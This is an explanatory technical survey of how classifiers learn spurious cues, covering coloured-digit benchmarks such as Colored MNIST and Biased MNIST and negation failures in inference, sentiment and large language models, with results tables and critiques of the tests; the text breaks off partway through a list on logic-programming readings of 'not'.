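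In training, colour predicted the label correctly 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while shape was right 75% of the time in both. Someone comparing the environments could have noticed that colour was the less stable predictor. Invariant risk minimisation, the method the dataset was designed to test, uses this difference and reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment. But colour was more accurate than shape in both training environments, so there was little reason to expect a test where it would be wrong 90% of the time.

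A better answer to the objection requires datasets in which shape determines the label completely. A network that still relies on colour in such datasets is using the worse of two available predictors.

### Removing the label noise

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues made such a version with two labels. They gave each digit a random colour, then randomly kept or discarded the image with a probability that depended on whether the colour matched the label. In one training environment they kept 90% of the matching images and 10% of the others, and in the second they kept 80% and 20%. In the test environment they kept 10% of the matching images and 90% of the others. The colour rule is still right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test, but the shape rule is now always right. Since the image determines the label, this version is also a covariate shift in the strict sense.

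They trained an MLP on different numbers of images from each version. Test accuracy after ordinary training was as follows:

| Training images | Original Colored MNIST | Shape determines the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22.0 | 52.7 |
| 5,000 | 24.8 | 76.1 |
| 10,000 | 25.3 | 84.2 |
| 30,000 | 30.1 | 90.1 |
| 60,000 | 28.0 | 91.9 |

These results support part of the objection. When shape was the better predictor, classifiers trained in the ordinary way mostly learned to use it, given enough examples. On the original version, sixty times as much data added only six points, as we would expect if colour is the best predictor in the training data regardless of how many images it contains.

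But colour still caused errors. With 1,000 images the network did little better than a coin toss, although shape predicted every label. Some of those errors would occur with so few examples even if colour were not misleading. With 60,000 images the error was still 8%, compared with less than 1% for LeNet-5 on ordinary MNIST, even though LeNet-5 has to tell ten digits apart. The two networks differ in design, so this comparison is rough.

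In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues used all ten digits as labels and assigned a colour to each. In one training environment, every digit had its assigned colour. In the other, 90% did and the rest had a random colour. All test digits had random colours. A convolutional network scored 60.27% on this test after ordinary training. After training on images with the colours shuffled, so that colour carried no information about the digit, it scored 99.03%.

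The correlation between colour and digit therefore lowered the network's accuracy by about 39 points, on a test with familiar colours and ordinary handwriting. The objection fails here because shape predicted the label 100% of the time in training, while colour did so about 95.5% of the time. Training ran for only 2,000 steps of 128 images, or about six passes through the data, so we can't tell whether a longer run would have shifted the network towards shape.

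### Nearly perfect scores

Colour must predict the label almost perfectly in training to cause a failure that an in-domain test completely misses. It does in Biased MNIST, a dataset from *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019). *RC2020 Report* (2021), an attempt to reproduce that work, describes how the dataset is built. Each of the ten digits has its own background colour, which appears with probability ρ. Otherwise, the digit gets one of the other nine colours. The in-domain test uses the same ρ as the training set. The "unbiased" test sets ρ to 0.1, so colour does not help predict the digit.

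Classifiers trained in the ordinary way scored 100% on the in-domain test. On the unbiased test, where guessing would score 10%, they scored 10.4% with ρ at 0.999 and 33.4% with ρ at 0.997. A breakdown by digit and colour showed high accuracy for digits on their usual background and low accuracy for the others.

The in-domain score is 100%, but a classifier that looked only at the background would score 99.9%. On a test set of 10,000 images, it would make only ten more errors than one that identified every digit correctly. The complaint that the original dataset never produced an impressive score therefore does not apply to Biased MNIST.

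Failure on the recoloured test digits is evidence that the network relied on colour, but weaker evidence that it ignored a clearly better feature. If the training set has 60,000 images and ρ, the share of digits on the background colour that matches their label, is 0.999, only about 60 digits are on the wrong background. Someone who had never seen a numeral and was given these pictures with ten arbitrary labels would probably think the task was to name colours. People choose shape because they already know what digits are. The network has only the labels to learn from, and they fit both interpretations almost equally well.

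A ρ of 0.997 leaves about 180 exceptions, roughly 120 more than at the previous setting, and those extra images were enough to raise unbiased accuracy by 23 points. A fix described in the same paper reached 64.2% at the same ρ, so a classifier could have learned a better rule from these training images.

The effect of such exceptions is clearer if we estimate accuracy on only the test digits with misleading colours. The figures below assume that the networks correctly classified every digit with a matching colour.

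| Dataset | Training images with a misleading colour | Accuracy on test digits with a misleading colour |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels, no noise, 60,000 images | 15% | 91% |
| Ten labels, random colours in the test | 4.5% | 56% |
| Biased MNIST, ρ = 0.997 | 0.3% | 26% |
| Biased MNIST, ρ = 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

These experiments use different networks, colours and numbers of labels, so the rows don't form a single curve. Still, they suggest that reliance on colour is a matter of degree and depends heavily on how often the training data contradict the colour rule.

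### How to count the exceptions

In *Learning from Failure* (2020), Nam and colleagues coloured the digits themselves instead of the backgrounds, and made training sets in which the colour matched the label for 99.5%, 99%, 98% or 95% of the digits. They also added random noise to each colour to vary how cleanly the colours separated the digits. In their experience, a classifier was more likely to go wrong when the misleading feature was easy to learn, a pattern related to simplicity bias.

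*Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) used the same four levels for its own coloured digits. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) gives the exact counts. The most one-sided set has 54,751 digits in the matching colour and 249 in another, and the least one-sided has 52,551 and 2,449.

*Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) points out that recognising the digit is the only valid rule that works for both kinds of image. But a network can also fit the training set by following colour and memorising the 249 exceptions. Both solutions have zero training error, and their in-domain accuracy would differ by less than half a point. Only a test with many mismatched digits separates them clearly.

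For this reason, Nam and colleagues reported accuracy on an unbiased test and on the mismatched digits alone. The score on mismatched digits can also mislead, because a classifier can improve it by giving too little weight to ordinary images. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) therefore added a score for digits in the matching colour. It found that the repair from *Learning from Failure* did better than its own method on mismatched digits but much worse on matching ones.

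The choice of test images matters too. *REPAIR* (2019) trained a convolutional network on digits whose colour predicted the label, then tested it on plain MNIST. The network did poorly, and the paper concludes that it had learned nothing about digits. That may be too strong, because grey digits were also unfamiliar to a network trained on coloured ones. Tests that pair the training colours with different digits avoid this problem.

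### Which version is closest to real data?

People label most image datasets by looking at the pictures. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues argue that in such datasets the shape of the object usually contains everything the label depends on, so the versions without label noise resemble them more closely. They make an exception for blurred objects, because the person labelling one may rely on the background, which then contains information about the label that the object doesn't.

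The original Colored MNIST is closer to tasks where the label comes from somewhere other than the image. Arjovsky and colleagues mention X-rays labelled with biopsy results. The visible signs of a tumour may not determine the biopsy result, just as a digit's shape doesn't determine its noisy label. Some other feature of the image could then predict the label better than those signs in training and still fail at another hospital.

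Another version, from Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, shows that a misleading feature can be hard to find even when someone is looking for it. The colour depends on whether step 2 flipped the label. In training, most digits with a flipped label are green and most of the others are red. Flips are equally likely for both labels, so a check would find almost no correlation between colour and label. Yet a network can recognise the digit and reverse its answer whenever the digit is green. This strategy is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. After ordinary training on 60,000 images, the network scored 32.4% in the test.

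## How do trained text classifiers fail on negated sentences?

One version of Colored MNIST rewarded a network for recognising a digit and then reversing its answer whenever the digit was green. Text classifiers legitimately need a similar rule, because a negation cue (a word or affix such as "not", "never", "no" or "un-") often reverses the correct label. But a cue can also leave the label unchanged. For example, "The film was not good" is negative, while "The film was good, and not too long" is positive.

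A classifier can go wrong in two opposite ways: it can overreact, changing its answer when a cue leaves the correct label the same, or be insensitive, keeping its answer when a cue changes the correct label. Most of the evidence for both errors dates from 2018 to 2022 and concerns networks that are small by today's standards, though researchers tested some of them again in 2025 and 2026.

### Why counting words fails

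A simple sentiment classifier gives every word a fixed weight, adds up the weights and labels the text positive if the total is above zero. Suppose "enjoyed" has a weight of +2, "hated" has −2 and every other word has 0. The sentence "I can't say I enjoyed it" then scores +2, so the classifier wrongly labels it positive. Giving "can't" a negative weight, such as −3, would correct this error.

| Sentence | Right answer | Total if "can't" is 0 | Total if "can't" is −3 |
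|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoyed it | positive | +2 | +2 |
| I can't say I enjoyed it | negative | +2 (wrong) | −1 |
| I can't say I hated it | not negative | −2 (wrong) | −5 (wrong) |
| I enjoyed it and can't wait for the sequel | positive | +2 | −1 (wrong) |

The new weight corrects one insensitive answer, makes another worse and adds an overreaction. No other weight would solve the problem, because "can't say I" adds the same amount to any sentence. The version with "enjoyed" therefore always scores four points higher than the version with "hated", when it should score lower. For much the same reason, a linear digit classifier can't correctly classify both ordinary and inverted images.

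Neural networks can do better because their later layers respond to combinations of words. Many of the networks tested are versions of BERT or RoBERTa. Google first trained BERT to fill in missing words in a large body of text, and RoBERTa has a similar design but more of this training. Developers then fine-tune such a network, continuing its training on labelled examples of one task. Whether it learns to handle negation depends partly on whether those examples require it.

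### Annotation artifacts

The workers who wrote SNLI and MNLI had to produce a false statement about each premise, which they could do quickly by negating something. For a caption describing a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, call the patterns that such habits leave in a dataset "annotation artifacts".

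Negation would become a predictive cue in a hypothetical dataset where workers wrote three hypotheses for each of 1,000 premises and used negation much more often when they needed a contradiction.

| Label | With a negation | Without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Neutral | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Contradiction | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Every label in this table can be correct, and most contradictions contain no negation at all. Yet 75% of the hypotheses with a negation are contradictions, compared with a third of all hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues measured such links with pointwise mutual information:

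PMI(word, label) = log [P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label))]

In the invented table, negation and contradiction occur together 0.05/(0.0667 × 0.3333) = 2.25 times as often as they would if they were unrelated.

In a sample of 82,462 pairs from MNLI, 77% of hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the others, as calculated from counts in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) finds few counterexamples, with only 1,521 entailments containing "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" among 206,175 training pairs. It also reports that ordinary classifiers tend to do worst on neutral pairs with one of these words, as we would expect if they rely too heavily on negation words to predict contradiction.

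To measure how well the artifacts predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier called fastText on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can properly tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, but the classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always giving the most common label would score 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched test and 52.3% on the mismatched one, against about 35% for the most common label. The mismatched test has premises from new genres, but workers wrote its hypotheses under the same instructions, so their habits carried over.

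Negation can explain only a small part of the SNLI result. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, found a negation in 1.19% of SNLI's sentences. Even if all of these sentences were hypotheses labelled as contradictions, negation would account for at most about 1.6 of the 33 points that a guesser gains. The other points must come from other habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. "Sleeping" signals a contradiction because it rules out almost any activity in a photograph, and "cat" does because many of the photographs show dogs. Neutral hypotheses often add a purpose or a reason. Entailments tend to use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", both of which appear in the example in the workers' instructions.

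Gururangan and colleagues tested whether classifiers that see both sentences also use these patterns. They split the test sets into an Easy part, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a Hard part, which it had mislabelled. The best of three strong models of the time scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. On matched MNLI, the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%.

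Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The gap supports this, but the models must also have used the premise a great deal, because a model that used the hypothesis exactly as fastText did would score 0% on the Hard part. Hard examples may also be difficult for other reasons, such as unusual wording.

Hypotheses can give away their labels even when a language model writes them instead of crowd workers. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained BERT on SNLI's hypotheses alone and tested it on hypotheses written by GPT-4. It scored 88% on these and 72% on SNLI's own, so GPT-4's hypotheses contain some of the same giveaways, perhaps in a more regular form. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), single words and negation features were enough to predict, with more than 78% accuracy,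 which hypotheses a hypothesis-only model would label with high confidence.

### Adding "and false is not true"

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) began *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* by analysing 100 mistakes made by one of the best MNLI models. They attributed 13 of them to words such as "no" and "not", which had drawn the model towards "contradiction". In one example, the premise said that enthusiasm for a Broadway show was dwindling, and the hypothesis said that people were no longer attending it enthusiastically. The correct label was "entailment", but the model answered "contradiction".

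For a larger test, they added the clause "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MNLI's development set, a held-out set for trying out models. The clause is always true, so adding it doesn't change the correct label. As a control without negation, they separately added "and true is true". The table gives accuracy on the matched genres, where random guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Original | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" |
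|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked BiLSTM with shortcuts | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 |
| BiLSTM with gated attention | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 53.7 | 49.5 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 |
| Plain BiLSTM | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 |
| Sum of word vectors (CBOW) | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 |

The first five models use a BiLSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. The sixth ignores word order. On average, the clause with "not" lowered the six models' scores by 23 points and the clause without it lowered them by 17, so about three-quarters of the drop was not due to negation.

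The kinds of error support the same conclusion. If the models had treated "not" as a sign of contradiction, they would have answered "contradiction" more often, but Naik and colleagues found no such increase for the leading models. The extra mistakes were wrong answers of "neutral", probably because the added words made the two sentences less alike. The remaining 6 points could be due to "not", but they could also be due to "false", which is an unusual word in a hypothesis. Overall, the test is good evidence that an irrelevant clause distracts these models but weak evidence that they overreact to negation.

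After training on examples that contained the clause, the plain BiLSTM scored 68.9% on the same test, but only 49.0% when the clause was changed to "green is not red". The model had apparently learned to ignore only that particular string of words.

Hossain and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment that gives more direct evidence of overreaction. Adding negation cues to SNLI hypotheses reduced accuracy almost to zero on pairs labelled entailment or neutral. Such a large drop is hard to explain unless the classifiers had learned to link negation with contradiction, although some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible, because a stray "nobody" can make a sentence's meaning unclear.

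### CheckList

The opposite error is easiest to see in sentiment classifiers. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted a method from software engineering, where testers check a program's behaviour one function at a time without looking at its code. In their method, CheckList, a tester lists the abilities that a task needs, such as vocabulary, negation and tolerance of typing errors, and writes up to three types of test for each:

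- A minimum functionality test consists of simple sentences whose right labels are known.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer a certain way. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its sentiment more positive.

Templates produce the negated sentences in bulk. For example, the template "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" produces 12 sentences, including "I can't say I like the food", from two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service"). Longer word lists produce many more. Google's commercial sentiment classifier failed on 76.4% of sentences of this type.

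Ribeiro and colleagues tested the paid services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, together with versions of BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on SST-2. The table gives failure rates in percent. The first row is a control without negation.

| Type of sentence | Right answer | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That is a private aircraft" | neutral | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
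| "This aircraft is not private" | neutral | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| "The food is not poor" | positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" | negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | negative | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

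The failure rate depends heavily on where the negation appears. Amazon's classifier failed on 29.4% of sentences like "The food is not poor", where "not" comes just before the word it modifies, and on every sentence with the negation at the end. These failures look like those the word-counting rule would make if it gave the negation a weight of zero. The word "awful" determines the answer, and "but it wasn't" has too little effect to change it.

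The commercial classifiers also failed more often on neutral sentences with a negation than on those without one. Microsoft's failure rate rose from 0% to 40.4%, and Amazon's rose from 4.8% to 74.2%. The classifiers probably treated "not" as a sign of a negative opinion. The neutral results for BERT and RoBERTa are mostly uninformative, because SST-2 has only positive and negative labels and neither network had learned to predict "neutral".

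RoBERTa was the most accurate on all four kinds of sentence with a negated opinion, although it had learned sentiment from film reviews and the tests were about air travel. The companies, by contrast, sold their classifiers for wider use, including on social media. The table probably understates the accuracy of all five classifiers, since Ribeiro and colleagues chose to publish tests with high failure rates.

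The team behind Microsoft's classifier already had its own benchmark for negation and years of customer feedback, but it found many previously unknown bugs in a session of about five hours with CheckList. The team reported that CheckList tested even negation much more thoroughly than its own benchmark did.

Two tests on another task suggest that a fine-tuned network may learn a simple rule about the word "not" instead of learning negation. BERT and RoBERTa classified whether two questions had the same meaning. RoBERTa always distinguished becoming "a biased person" from becoming a person "who is not biased". But it failed on 88.6% of pairs like "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative", which have the same meaning. A rule that two questions differ whenever only one contains "not" would produce both results, although the first result alone would have suggested that RoBERTa understood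 negation.

### Sentences that people actually wrote

Templates can show that a classifier lacks a general rule for negation, but not how often this matters to its users. Few people would write some of the test sentences, such as a complaint about a pilot that includes "given it's a Tuesday". The same networks did much better on natural sentences. BERT correctly labelled 91.5% of the SST-2 validation sentences that contain a negation, and RoBERTa 93.9%, only about a percentage point below their overall scores.

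Part of the explanation is that many negations in film reviews don't affect the label. In *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) examined all 263 negated examples in the validation set and found that removing the negation would not change the correct label in 63% of them. For example, "sheer, unrelenting wretchedness" is negative with or without the "un-". A classifier that ignored every negation but made no other mistakes would therefore get 63% of these sentences right.

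RoBERTa clearly did more than that. Its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and here weights both labels equally, was 0.95 where the negation was unimportant and 0.86 where it was important. This gap is hard to see in the average over all negated sentences, which was 0.93. The gap on these natural sentences is real, but far smaller than the worst failure rates on templates.

In *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) trained four kinds of classifier, from a bag of words to BERT, on six datasets of news, reviews, tweets and other short posts. They collected the test sentences that all four got wrong, discarded those with faulty labels and examined the remaining 836. They identified negation as a difficulty in 97 of these. Mixed opinions (185), unusual spelling (180) and idioms (132) were more common.

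Barnes and colleagues also compared negated sentences that the classifiers got right with ones they got wrong. The negation was irrelevant, meaning that it did not apply to the words expressing the opinion, in 80% of the correct cases but only 25% of the mistakes. The odds of a mistake were therefore (75/25)/(20/80) = 12 times as high when the negation applied to the opinion as when it did not. They infer that sentiment classifiers learn to ignore most negations. The sentences came from ordinary reviews, posts and news, so this insensitivity is not limited to artificial sentences.

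The same comparison suggests that CheckList's templates exaggerate some difficulties. In natural sentences, the negation and the opinion word were on average 2.7 words apart in the mistakes and 2.5 in the correct cases, so long gaps were not the main problem. Negation of a whole clause, as in "I don't think it is a particularly interesting film", appeared in 8% of the mistakes and 3% of the correct cases. Such sentences seem to be harder to classify, but they are too rare to affect an overall score much.

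### Negation in inference datasets

Hossain and colleagues (2020) used an automatic detector to measure the share of sentences in the inference datasets that contain at least one negation. In ordinary English, the share ranged from 8.69% in Wikipedia to 29.92% in written conversations, and was above 22% in reviews and books. It was 22.63% in MNLI, but only 7.16% in RTE (an older, smaller dataset with two labels, "entailment" and "no entailment") and 1.19% in SNLI. SNLI has so few negations because people describe photographs by stating what is in them.

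They then examined 100 negated pairs from each dataset by hand. A reader could ignore the negation and still give the right label in 76% of the pairs from RTE, 48% from SNLI and 52% from MNLI. For example, "A man with no shirt on is performing with a baton" implies that a man is doing something with a baton, whether or not he is wearing a shirt. Negations mattered least often in neutral pairs, where they could be ignored in 93% of pairs from SNLI and 83% from MNLI.

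To make negation matter more, Hossain and colleagues took 500 pairs from each dataset and added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. This gave 4,500 new pairs, which people then labelled. One original pair and its three variants look like this:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| Two people are working on computers | Two people are near the computers | entailment |
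| Two people are not working on computers | Two people are near the computers | neutral |
| Two people are working on computers | Two people are not near computers | contradiction |
| Two people are not working on computers | Two people are not near computers | neutral |

Negating the premise makes the pair neutral, because people who aren't working on computers may still be sitting next to them. A classifier that ignored negation would label all four pairs "entailment" and get the three new ones wrong. A classifier that labelled every pair containing "not" as "contradiction" would get only one of the three right.

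Three fine-tuned networks did much worse on the new pairs. These are the results for RoBERTa, the best of them on average, as percentages of right answers:

| | RTE | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original development set | 75.8 | 91.6 | 87.9 |
| Its pairs with a negation | 78.1 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| New negated pairs | 62.5 | 51.9 | 66.7 |
| Always giving the new pairs' most common label | 78.9 | 56.5 | 39.3 |

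The second row shows how an in-domain test can mislead. RoBERTa did worse on the new pairs from RTE and SNLI than a program that always gave the same answer, even though it had shown no trouble with the negated examples in the original data.

The fall was largest on SNLI, where negation is rarest, and the position of the added "not" mattered. RoBERTa scored 63.6% when only the hypothesis contained it and 46.4% when only the premise did. SNLI's premises are photo captions, and "Two people are not working on computers" would be an unusual caption, so unfamiliar input probably contributed to these errors. But accuracy also fell by 21 points on MNLI, which contains about as much negation as ordinary English, so exposure to negated sentences was evidently not enough to prevent the errors.

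The new pairs differ from the old ones in more than negation. Most of the new SNLI pairs are neutral, whereas the original dataset has equal numbers of all three labels, so a network that had learned to give each answer equally often would lose some accuracy. The labels are also less certain for MNLI, where agreement between annotators was 0.72 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 for SNLI and 0.85 for RTE. Accuracy alone also doesn't separate mistakes caused by ignoring a negation from those caused by overreacting to one.

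### Retests in 2025 and 2026

In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) tested four fine-tuned networks on the same pairs. They note that larger, newer language models may handle negation better, but that small ones remain cheaper to use.

| Network | RTE: original → negated | SNLI: original → negated | MNLI: original → negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 64.6 → 52.7 | 89.9 → 44.8 | 84.5 → 63.5 |
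| BERT-large | 67.5 → 53.4 | 91.6 → 50.0 | 86.2 → 67.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 70.8 → 58.7 | 92.1 → 55.2 | 87.8 → 67.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 83.4 → 84.7 | 93.1 → 56.0 | 90.6 → 69.9 |

The failure is clearly reproducible. RoBERTa-large, the strongest of the four models, had no difficulty with the negated pairs from RTE but lost 37 points on those from SNLI. Its 56.0% on SNLI was about what it would have scored by always choosing the most common label. Since the same network can handle added negations after training on one dataset and fail after training on another, its design can't be the whole explanation. The RTE result deserves some caution, though, because nearly 79% of the new RTE pairs have the same label.

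*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports results on NaN-NLI, a set of premise-hypothesis pairs that test negations applying to only part of a clause. In "He arrived not long ago", for instance, the man did arrive. A strict score counts a premise as correct only if the classifier labels all of its hypotheses correctly. RoBERTa trained on MNLI had a strict score of 25.0% in the original 2022 study, and extra training on text about negation raised this only to 27.1%. Strict scores are always low compared with ordinary accuracy. For example, a classifier with a 70% chance of labelling each hypothesis correctly, independently, would score 24% on premises with four hypotheses. RoBERTa's 25.0% therefore means that it labelled every hypothesis correctly for only a quarter of the premises, not that three-quarters of its answers were wrong.

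Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, inserted negations into about 200 sentences and gave them to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2. They expected the predicted sentiment to change every time, but it changed in only 28.5% of cases. However, their automatic rules often put the negation where it doesn't reverse the sentiment. One output was "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence", which is barely grammatical and is not praise. DistilBERT switched its answer on this sentence from negative to positive, as the test required, yet Karanam and Bhargav list it among the failures. The 28.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often DistilBERT mishandles negation in sentences people might actually write.

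## Do current language and vision-language models handle negation?

Chatbots use large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next word instead of choosing a label. Researchers first tested how negation affects these predictions by having BERT fill in blanks. Studies in 2020 by Allyson Ettinger and by Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found that BERT had trouble telling negated statements from affirmative ones. Using larger models did not seem to fix this. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) asked text generators to complete 3,360 statements such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", where "painkiller" and "drug" count as wrong endings. Within one family of models, the smallest did best and the larger ones did worse, although the weighted rate of wrong endings stayed below 15% at every size. On inference tasks with negation, size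 made almost no difference and most models did no better than guessing. Only a recent model fine-tuned to follow instructions scored above chance.

### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

In October 2026, Yoon, Lim and colleagues tested much newer models in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*. They took questions from six existing benchmarks: two on facts, two on reasoning about invented worlds and two on pictures. They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each question, so that "What is the capital of India?" became "What isn't the capital of India?". A language model checked the results and rejected 17%, mostly because "never" added a sense of time. The final test used about half of the remaining 105,048 pairs of questions.

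The scoring has three steps, each of which uses only the cases that passed the one before:

1. Did the model answer the original question correctly?
2. Did it give a different answer to the negated question?
3. Was the new answer of the right kind, such as a city when the question asks about a capital?

The table gives average percentages over the benchmarks. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

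| Model | Original question right | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 28.9 | 87.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 47.4 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 97.8 |

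Even the best model repeated its original answer in more than a third of cases. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always the right type, so the models rarely gave answers unrelated to the question.

On average, the six open models were more likely to repeat their original answer to the negated question when they had been more confident in it. We would expect the opposite if they used the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain to rule Madrid out. Models also tended to have a default answer to negated questions of a given type, such as "Paris" for capitals, which is wrong only when the question is about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answer less often when the default was also their original answer.

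### How fair is the test?

"What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question. A person might take the "not" for a misprint and answer "Madrid". Someone who wanted a different city would more likely ask for "a Spanish city other than the capital". The model that screened the questions had instructions to judge grammar and meaning, and not to reject a question for sounding unusual.

The oddness probably explains some of the repeated answers, but it doesn't easily explain the effect of favourites. If a model were correcting supposed misprints, there would be no obvious reason for it to do so more often when the original answer was its favourite.

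The models also answered only 32% to 54% of the original questions correctly. The results therefore cover the questions that were easier for each model, on which it was probably more confident and so more likely to repeat its answer. The scoring also favours the models, because a changed answer counts as a success even if it is factually wrong. If someone has two occupations, for example, a model could give one for the original question and the other for the negated question, and still pass.

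The results show that the problem persisted in widely used commercial models. They don't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 would repeat themselves, because the list doesn't include those models.

### Do larger models do better?

Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of changed answers rose from 39.1% at 4 billion weights to 47.4% at 12 billion and 62.6% at 27 billion, the opposite of the trend Truong and colleagues found in 2023. Across families, though, size and general knowledge predict this share poorly. GPT-5.6 Luna answered more of the original questions correctly than the largest Gemma, but changed its answers less often.

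In *Thunder-NUBench*, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can identify exactly what a negation denies, and found that larger models tended to be more accurate. Each of the 1,261 questions gives a sentence and four candidates for its negation. For example, the logical opposite of "He submitted the report and attended the meeting" is that he failed to do at least one of these things. The wrong options for such a sentence are a "local" negation that denies only part of it ("He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting"), a contradiction without a negation word, and a paraphrase.

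Llama 3.1 8B answered 53.6% of questions incorrectly in one version of the test, compared with the 75% expected from guessing. In about three-quarters of its errors, it chose a local negation, which covers only part of the sentence. It had apparently learned to look for a negation but not to check how much of the sentence the negation covered. That check is harder than what most everyday uses of "not" require. People did well on average when So and colleagues gave them the test, but some found it difficult.

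Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning a model to carry out written requests, is a likely reason for the change since 2023. It improved most of the model families that So and colleagues tested. Most of the models in the 2023 study were trained only to continue text, and the one that did better than guessing on inference was instruction-tuned.

### When the meaning of "not" is ambiguous

Some apparent failures come from the wording of the question. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models premises such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party" and asked yes-or-no questions about what follows from them. They switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and compared two ways of negating the same question, "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?". They did the same with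 "invalid" and "not valid".

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% on questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 17.5% on questions with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 78.1% to 20.8%. The scores with "not" are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models answered by some consistent rule that conflicted with the answer key. Sonnet answered "yes" to 84.5% of the questions with "not".

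In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that he might come?" usually invites the answer "yes, it is correct". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. The models may therefore have answered the question as most people would, in which case the 60-point drop is poor evidence that they handle negation badly.

The answer key also treats conclusions that don't follow from the premise as false. "Savir might be at the party" doesn't imply that he will probably be there, so the key lists "no" as the correct answer to "Is it true that it is probable...?" and "yes" to "Is it false that it is probable...?". But the premise leaves open how probable his attendance is, so a careful reader could decline to call the conclusion either true or false. This may partly explain why Opus 4.7 scored only 24.8% on negated questions about inferences that don't hold.

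### When the prompt specifies the meaning

Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, took the opposite approach and told models exactly how to interpret "not". They used sets of rules in which "not q" holds if nothing establishes q, a convention common in logic programming. Suppose there are two rules: Ann is the culprit if Ben is not, and Ben is the culprit if Ann is not. Either of them could be the culprit without breaking a rule. Whether the rules make Ann the culprit depends on the convention in force:

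- Under a credulous reading the answer is yes, because it holds in at least one consistent account.
- Under a sceptical reading the answer is no, because it does not hold in every consistent account.
- Under the well-founded reading, which allows a third value, the answer is "undefined".
- A program that tries to prove each statement in turn goes round in circles and never answers.

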